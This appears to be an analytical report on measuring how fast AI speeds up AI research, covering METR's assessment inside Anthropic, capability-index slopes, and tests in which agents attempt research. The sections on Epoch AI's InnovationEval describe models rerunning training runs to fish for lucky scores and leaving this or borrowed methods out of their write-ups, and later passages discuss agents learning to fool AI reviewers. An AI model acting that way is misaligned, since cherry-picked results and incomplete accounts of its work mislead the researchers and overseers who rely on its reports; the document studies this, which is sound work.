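*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. If researchers are moving from coding to other work, that would suggest coding and that other work are complements, and that coding uplift is larger than the eightfold code figure. But people also spend more time in meetings when a company grows, so records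 of time spent coding would be better evidence.

### How much of the research AI performs

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for one of the measures it proposes, the share of AI R&D that AI itself performs. It said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This is much lower than the 80% of merged code that Claude wrote, but the two figures are compatible because a person can direct research while Claude writes all the code for it.

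AI's share of work does not show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose people at a laboratory do 100 tasks a month. If AI takes over 26 of them, its share is 26% and people have time for something else. If people keep all 100 and AI adds 35 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is again 26% (35 out of 135), but people have saved no time. One reader, commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless because having AI changes which work a company does.

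A fixed list of tasks would partly solve this problem, because minor new tasks would not be on the list and so could not inflate the result. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed one in June, modelled on the task lists that economists use to track automation in other jobs. The proposal divides the work of a frontier developer into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

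The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, and it calls the list a first attempt that may describe some tasks wrongly or leave others out. An average could also mislead, so the individual ratings would be more useful than any total. If AI fully automated 50 of 60 tasks and did nothing for the other 10, the average would be 4.2 out of 5, but the overall speed of the work would still depend on the 10 tasks left to people.

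Outsiders cannot recalculate the 26%, because the records of who led which piece of work are inside Anthropic. They cannot check the code count or the session records either. Public code is easier to examine. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI merged into the public repository of its coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 500 accounts had contributed, so Epoch AI focused on 41 official collaborators with permission to change the code. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but Codex is a product, and its repository contains little of the research that goes into training a model.

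The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could check how it classifies work as led by Claude and whether the definition stays the same from quarter to quarter. The public would still depend on what the company lets the evaluators publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment.

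## Direct tests of whether AI can do AI research

Capability, loss and code output could all improve faster while people still did the most important thinking. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to do the research that improves AI. Some researchers therefore test directly whether AI can do research, by giving an agent a research problem and judging what it produces.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI could take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most predicted that AI R&D would speed up significantly once models solved the engineering tests of the time. Models have since solved many such tests, so the harder question now is what they can do when no person chooses the goal.

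### Tests of research engineering

METR's RE-Bench, which also supplies some of the timed tasks behind the time horizon, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning problems. Both work under a time limit, and a program scores the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many later tests of this kind. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, and PostTrainBench tests how well they can improve small language models in a fixed time. In all of these tests, the agents are given the goal and the measure of success.

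Agents quickly became good at such work. They have beaten human results on the NanoGPT speedrun and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) considers effectively saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had also saturated most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests by February 2026. Reinforcement learning probably helped, since it works best on tasks of this kind.

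In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its own agents handle the less tidy work of everyday engineering (*Research acceleration*, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

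On METR's curve, 46% success at that length would mean a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, while METR's latest tests give the best models a 50% horizon of about a week. The two sets of tasks differ, and part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, so the two results could be compatible if OpenAI measured task length by its own staff's working time.

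### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers a whole research project, from the first idea to the final analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results, from October. Epoch AI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars.

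Epoch AI compared Sol's and Fable 5's methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5.

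Sol gets 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. Epoch AI got 15% by comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If chance moves scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models recognized this problem but did the reruns anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the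 earlier work behind them.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. This suggests that implementing the idea was an obstacle, in addition to coming up with it.

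The leak makes progress hard to track, since Epoch AI needs a new unseen discovery for each generation of models, and some discoveries may be harder than others. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because it worked well enough to publish, while many research ideas fail. Owen and Bye do not compare the models with human researchers who had the same starting point and budget, so 15% of SDPO's gain does not mean 15% of a typical researcher's ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI R&D, which may also have lowered its score, so the company's own staff might get more from the model.

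### Two unpublished papers

Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewers disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 89%.

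Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who had written the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. The answer was not yet online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first is about whether one can break a model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second is about how to detect when new data have made TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues later repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol.

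| Question | Model | Share of the $3,000 used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Claude Opus 4.8 | Just over a third | 2 out of 6 (reject) |
| TabPFN | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 40% | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| TabPFN, repeated | GPT-5.6 Sol | All, in just over two days | No novel contribution |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only by handling logistics, patching a bug in the agent software, extending a deadline and asking for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators on the project had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

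The agents started with reasonable ideas. The original authors thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On TabPFN, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no method of the required kind could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

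The agents could request AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also ignored instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, and they had six days, whereas the human authors took months. More time probably would not have made the two Opus papers good, since the agent left over half of its model budget unused both times and the graders objected mainly to its choice of data and its reasoning. Two questions are far too few to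 estimate how often agents would fail, but they are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering of a study without doing good research.

### Execution and judgment

Engineering execution means getting a chosen experiment to work. Research judgment means deciding which experiment is worth running, what its result shows and when to give up on an approach. An agent gets quick feedback on execution, because a broken program crashes and a faster one finishes sooner. A poor research direction may produce no error message, and it can take months to find out the work was not worth doing.

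Other tests show a similar weakness, including the one in which models designed evaluations for METR. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without human research input. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even the models with the highest ECI scores did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

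Models can produce new ideas, and they have made major discoveries in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. They seem to struggle most where no reliable check exists. AI reviewers might provide one, and developers could then train agents to satisfy them. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. But both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A useful test would give the reviewer a mixture of good and bad papers.

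Such training could also teach agents to fool the reviewer. In Epoch AI's test, the agents chased lucky scores, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The results may differ because Epoch AI's agents had a numerical score to raise, but the tests varied in too many other ways to be sure.

### What developers could record

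Test results leave open how much developers rely on AI in practice. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI R&D automation and its effects, which include:

| Metric | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI R&D skills, and randomized trials comparing people and AI | What AI could automate, and whether safety research is falling behind |
| Staff surveys | How much faster employees think they work |
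| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people have handed over important choices |
| Researchers' time | Which work people still do |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors people missed |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine people's control |
| Number of researchers, use of compute, and capital's share of spending | Whether the company is replacing labour with machines |
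| AI permission lists | What agents may do |

Chan and colleagues are interested in oversight as well as speed. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's output, that would be a greater concern than either change alone.

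Each metric is ambiguous on its own. If a company spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on compute, capital's share of this spending is 75%. Tripling the compute budget raises it to 90%, whether the company uses the extra chips for AI researchers or for a larger training run. Records of compute use would distinguish the two cases. Companies could keep many of these records cheaply, but some are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry totals.

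### Many agents working with people

The agents in these tests worked without a human researcher's judgment, which a laboratory can supply. If agents cut the engineering in a 20-week project from 14 weeks to 2, the project goes 2.5 times as fast, even if those agents would fail the whole project on their own. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research without automating open-ended projects. A low score in their test is therefore evidence against full automation, but it is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up researchers.

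A large team of agents could also make up for a low success rate. If one attempt in 50 produces a useful method and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one. At the scale of Epoch AI's test, those attempts would use 300,000 GPU-hours. Someone would then have to find the roughly two good results among 100 write-ups, many of which might claim success. At two days per write-up, this would take 200 working days. A reliable scoring program would remove most of that work, so large teams should help most on the well-specified problems at which agents are already strong.

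The attempts would not really be independent either. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on TabPFN, and a hundred copies of one model might all give up on the same promising idea. A person who noticed this on the first day could redirect all of them, but neither test measured how much that would help.

OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing larger tests in which agents try to improve on human recipes for developing models. Two of its sample tasks need about 18,000 and 21,000 GPU-hours per run, six or seven times what each model had in Epoch AI's test. The tasks should show whether agents can manage experiments closer to the scale of real model development. But OpenRSI uses fixed scoring programs, so the tasks will reveal less about whether agents can choose a worthwhile question.

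Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, consider how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would accelerate AI progress. They argue that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. One such experiment, for the teams of humans and AI agents that laboratories use now, would randomly assign similar projects to researchers with few or many agents, under a fixed compute budget. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

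## An outside assessment inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It searched the company's records, rather than running an experiment, for signs that research had sped up and that AI was the cause.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's team began on August 12 and finished on October 29, with roughly the working time of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

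*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

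METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks, among other things. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

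Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. But the hidden evidence may be inconclusive. METR says that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

The result went against expectations, which helps METR's credibility. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

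### From 15 points a year to 29

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the newer slope from METR's chart as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 puts the earlier slope at about 15 points a year.

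The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because it sets the spacing of the scale. If each point above 150 represented only 0.6 times as much improvement as a point below it, a recent slope of 29 points would equal about 17 of the lower points, and the acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to 1.1. If points above 150 represented more improvement instead, the acceleration would exceed 1.9. As with the ECI, we can't tell from benchmark scores which spacing is right, so the AECI alone gives no reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.1.

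Models are scoring increasingly close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which adds to the uncertainty. On a test with a discrimination of 0.1, scoring 52% instead of 50% adds 0.8 points to a model's capability score, while scoring 97% instead of 95% adds 5.3. A few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore shift the newest models' capability scores by the equivalent of months of progress. Faulty questions would tend to lower the best scores and hide some of the acceleration, while luck could make the slope steeper or shallower.

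The number of models is also small. METR dates the unreleased models on its chart by the day most Anthropic employees got access. Two of them have the same dates as released models and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay thinks these are different versions of the same pretrained models, in which case they add little independent information about the slope.

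### Why other developers' models lower the figure

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The AECI scores that Kaplan published in December suggest this is because OpenAI was improving faster than Anthropic from mid-2024 to early 2025. Anthropic's best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 140.5 in February 2025, or about 16 points a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 in April 2025, so the best score from either company rose by about 23 points a year. A later slope of 29 points a year is 1.8 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only 1.3 times the rate across both companies.

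According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would mean that its models improved faster before October 2025 than the chart shows and that the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, other companies' scores would be inflated, and comparing Claude models with each other would be the better guide.

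The second reading could hold even if other developers did not increase their tuning. OpenAI led for much of the period before October 2025, and Anthropic has led for much of the period since. If OpenAI's scores were always five points too high, they would raise the earlier part of the combined frontier more than the later part, making the acceleration look smaller. But the AECI can't distinguish this from a case in which OpenAI's models really were that good and Anthropic later caught up.

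METR's headline conclusion is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team held this view, and METR would not be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgment that draws on the redacted evidence, whereas the range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical interval for one index. METR is also uncertain how far the conclusion applies to tasks without clear answers.

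### A new slope or a single jump

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, belonged to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview's score 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the same line. At that point, the data fit one exceptional model at least as well as a faster trend.

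The date of the break also made a great difference. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave two estimates:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The apparent acceleration more than doubled when the break moved by less than three months. With the later date, the slope after the break reflected little more than the difference between two models released two months apart.

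By November, METR had more models to work with. The newer unreleased ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump, which is METR's answer to the idea that Mythos explains everything. dprkay, worried that METR's trend lines encouraged a particular reading of the chart, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw it in several ways:

| Version of the chart | Result |
|---|---|
| Jump at Mythos Preview, with a new slope straight afterwards | New slope 1.63 times the old one |
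| Jump at Mythos Preview, with a new slope ten weeks later | New slope 1.69 times the old one |
| Mythos-class models only | 27 to 29 points a year |
| Smaller models only | 34.8 points a year |

The first two versions fit the data well and suggest that a jump can explain only part of the 1.9-fold figure. The ten-week delay accounts for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and then train another with its help. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about twice the old pace.

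The trends in the last two rows of the table cannot both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic has been using Mythos to train its smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. Fitting one trend to both classes could make some of this catching up look like faster progress at the frontier.

Kaplan's December post gives scores for models that came after METR's assessment, which helps test whether Mythos was only a one-time jump. If it was, later models should have gone back to gaining about 15 points a year. According to the scores listed by 机器之心, the score for released models rose from 169.9 in June (Claude Fable 5) to 179.4 in November (Fable 5.2). That is 9.5 points in five months, compared with about 6 at the old rate. The score for unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a gain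 of 10.5 points in about three months, compared with about 4 at the old rate.

If each score could be off by three points either way, the difference between two scores could be off by about four. With that margin, the released models' gains are consistent with a return to the old slope, but the unreleased models' gains are not. The unreleased models gained points at a rate of about 42 a year, plus or minus about 17. That range includes METR's earlier estimate of 29, so these gains do not show that progress has sped up again since then.

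The recent gain could also be another jump, if the November model belongs to a larger class than its predecessors. But for most practical purposes, repeated jumps at short intervals are equivalent to a steeper slope.

The newest model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares this lead with the jump from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a reader replies that it is in line with the recent trend. At 29 points a year, the lead equals just under three months of progress. Another reader points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched together with Fable 5.2, gave Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.1. Kaplan's figure for Fable 5.2 is 2.3 points higher, perhaps because Anthropic had changed how it weights the benchmarks. That difference equals about a month of progress, so comparing scores within one list is safer than comparing them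 across documents.

### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate, and other changes would account for the remaining 0.2.

The public evidence for this figure is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. Cotra accepts the attribution but points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

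METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, having seen Anthropic's records of the compute used in each part of training. Compute growth may still contribute a great deal to the index's rise. If compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, and this added 6 points a year to the index in both periods, other factors would have added 9 points a year before that date and 23 after it.

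This does not fully settle the Mythos question. dprkay doubts that better methods alone could have put Mythos Preview so far ahead of Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic used unusually little compute for Opus 4.7. METR's statement may apply to compute growth over the whole period, in which case a larger training run could explain some of Mythos Preview's lead.

Interviews suggest how AI might be speeding up the work. One researcher told METR that implementing an idea once took a day or two, so people left some experiments untried, but that with AI they now test far more ideas. Employees had no consensus on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made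 them about 12 times faster, but METR treats this as very loose evidence.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. This fits poorly with a single straight line since October 2025. For the slope to stay the same while its main cause changed, the other factors must have faded at about the rate at which AI's help grew. This could happen if, for example, a laboratory got a burst of progress from expanding its reinforcement learning and then used the resulting models to keep up the pace. But dprkay's account, in which the slope has steepened more than once, doesn't require the two rates to match.

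nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's break is the reasoning boost arriving late, adds that nobody credited coding agents when OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Nor has the frontier as a whole doubled its pace twice. If OpenAI's doubling came from a new way of training, a similar one a year later at another company could have the same cause.

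This is a serious rival explanation for late 2025, and METR's view of that period is compatible with it. It explains October 2026 less well, because a boost from adopting a new method should weaken as the company uses up the easy gains, yet the unreleased models have matched or exceeded the faster pace. For the explanation to hold, the method would need to have large gains left after a year.

Data from OpenAI raise another difficulty. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that a company with models nearly as good as Anthropic's should show a similar benefit from AI, unless it pursues an entirely different strategy. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of coding tools by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor have also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

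If AI mainly helps by letting people try more ideas, we would expect more experiments. But a fixed supply of compute could prevent this, and researchers might use the extra help to choose or design experiments better. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster in 2026 than before, so the flat number of experiments does not show that its research has failed to speed up. It is better evidence that code and tokens are poor measures of research, and it is a reason to be less sure that METR's 80% would hold at another company.

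METR reports that AI working fully autonomously cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. For now, most of the effect METR attributes to AI comes from people using it to do their own research faster.

### A threshold set at two

Anthropic's safety policy makes the pace of progress a matter of compliance. Under the version in effect since July 2026, as Cotra summarizes it, the company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if two conditions hold:

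1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating this research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The baseline in the first condition is stricter than METR's. METR compares the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the average over that period was 15 points a year but the fastest sustained rate was 18, progress would have to reach 36 points a year, rather than 30, to meet the condition. The second condition is looser than METR's estimate because AI only has to be a plausible cause, so METR's 80% could be much too high without changing the answer.

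In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

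Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but no index in use could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. Applied to a baseline of 15 points a year, the two multipliers would produce scores less than half a point apart after a year, far less than the uncertainty in one model's score. A reader of the public report would have concluded that the company was below its threshold, while the private report described the question as unresolved.

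METR reviewed that part of the risk report alongside its assessment, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

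The company's position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Significant, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | First amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
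| November 10 | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

METR published its assessment on November 5, between the two versions of the prospectus. In the second version, Anthropic explained that it had based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that this is consistent with the system card from the day before, because the card assessed a single model and the filing concerned where the company's research was heading.

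Cotra had gone further on November 6, reading METR's results as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is about whether an estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, counts as observing a doubling. If the rule requires a best estimate of at least two, the AECI alone falls just short, and METR's broader judgment roughly meets it. If it requires confidence that the true figure is at least two, nobody has shown that. If the rule had instead required Anthropic to rule out a doubling to stay below the threshold, the company would have crossed it well before November.

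An early-warning rule can reasonably let the company act on its forecasts. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the new slope, and a rule that required a precise measurement could take effect several models too late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than benchmark scores. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts during its eleven weeks there, but the company removed the details from the published assessment, and METR had finished its work before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

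## What a steeper slope would mean

METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. Outsiders can still narrow down the cause of a steeper trend, because different causes should produce different patterns across the measures.

| Cause | Time horizon and indices | Pretraining loss | Uplift | Data that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Steepen for as long as compute grows faster | Falls faster | Rises afterwards | Compute used in each training run |
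| New training method, such as reinforcement learning | Steepen, mainly on work with checkable answers | Hardly changes if the method comes after pretraining | Rises afterwards | Scores with a small, fixed number of output tokens |
| Delayed gains released together | Jump, then return to the old slope | Drops, then returns to the old slope | Rises afterwards | Dates on which researchers found each method |
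| Tuning to benchmarks | Steepen on familiar tests only | No change | No change | Scores on tasks written after training |
| AI labour | Steepen some months after uplift rises | Falls faster if AI helps with pretraining | Rises beforehand | Compute multipliers found per month, and their size |

A better model makes its users faster regardless of why it improved, so a rise in uplift does not by itself indicate that AI labour caused the steeper slope. The order of events is more informative, because if AI labour is the cause, researchers have to speed up before model progress does.

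Capability indices started rising faster in 2024 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, which looks like the effect of a new training method. The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 could be due to delayed gains, AI labour or both.

Faster compute growth is the easiest cause to check. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to Anthropic's index, so fourfold growth each year adds 6 points a year. For compute to raise the slope from 15 points a year to 29, it would have to add 20 points a year, which requires hundredfold growth every year. METR is confident that compute did not grow that fast.

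A single unusually large training run is a more plausible explanation, but it would cause a one-time jump rather than a steeper slope. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a model about five times as large. At the same rate of points per increase in compute, five times the compute would add 7 points, and Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its trend. This is only a rough comparison, because price is a poor guide to training compute and the trend already included some growth in compute.

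A company that catches up with its rivals can also appear to accelerate. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and found no break in the overall frontier trend, only that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion meant much. Catching up also explains less now than it did in April, since by November the public frontier was about five months ahead of its own trend.

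Todd suggests watching the price of computing power too. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, while an American office worker earns about $50 an hour. If AI workers became as useful as people, companies would bid up the price of chips. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. This rise is evidence that AI labour is valuable, but it is weak evidence about research in particular, because customers compete with researchers for the same chips.

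### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

How much faster would researchers have to work for AI progress to double? The answer depends first on how much of that progress comes from better methods. Call this share *s*, and let *m* be the factor by which methods improve faster than before. If compute growth is unchanged, the total pace doubles when

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *m* = 2, or *m* = 1 + 1/*s*

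If methods supply 60% of progress, they must improve about 2.7 times as fast (1 + 1/0.6). The factor is 3 if they supply half and 2.25 if they supply 80%. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 therefore corresponds to methods supplying between half and two-thirds of progress.

In a Cobb-Douglas formula with labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*C*) as inputs, the pace at which methods improve is

*L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

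where *a* is the weight of labour. With Cotra's equal weighting, *a* is 0.5, and labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold.

Cotra's last step raises the required uplift to about tenfold. At a doubled pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the company hires no faster than before, so maintaining that pace after several months requires more uplift than it did at the start.

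Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This is more than the gain from having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave the company indifferent between having its AI tools and having staff who work without them but can each fit four hours of work into every hour.

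Tenfold is close to the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's informal staff polls, though polls of that kind are weak support.

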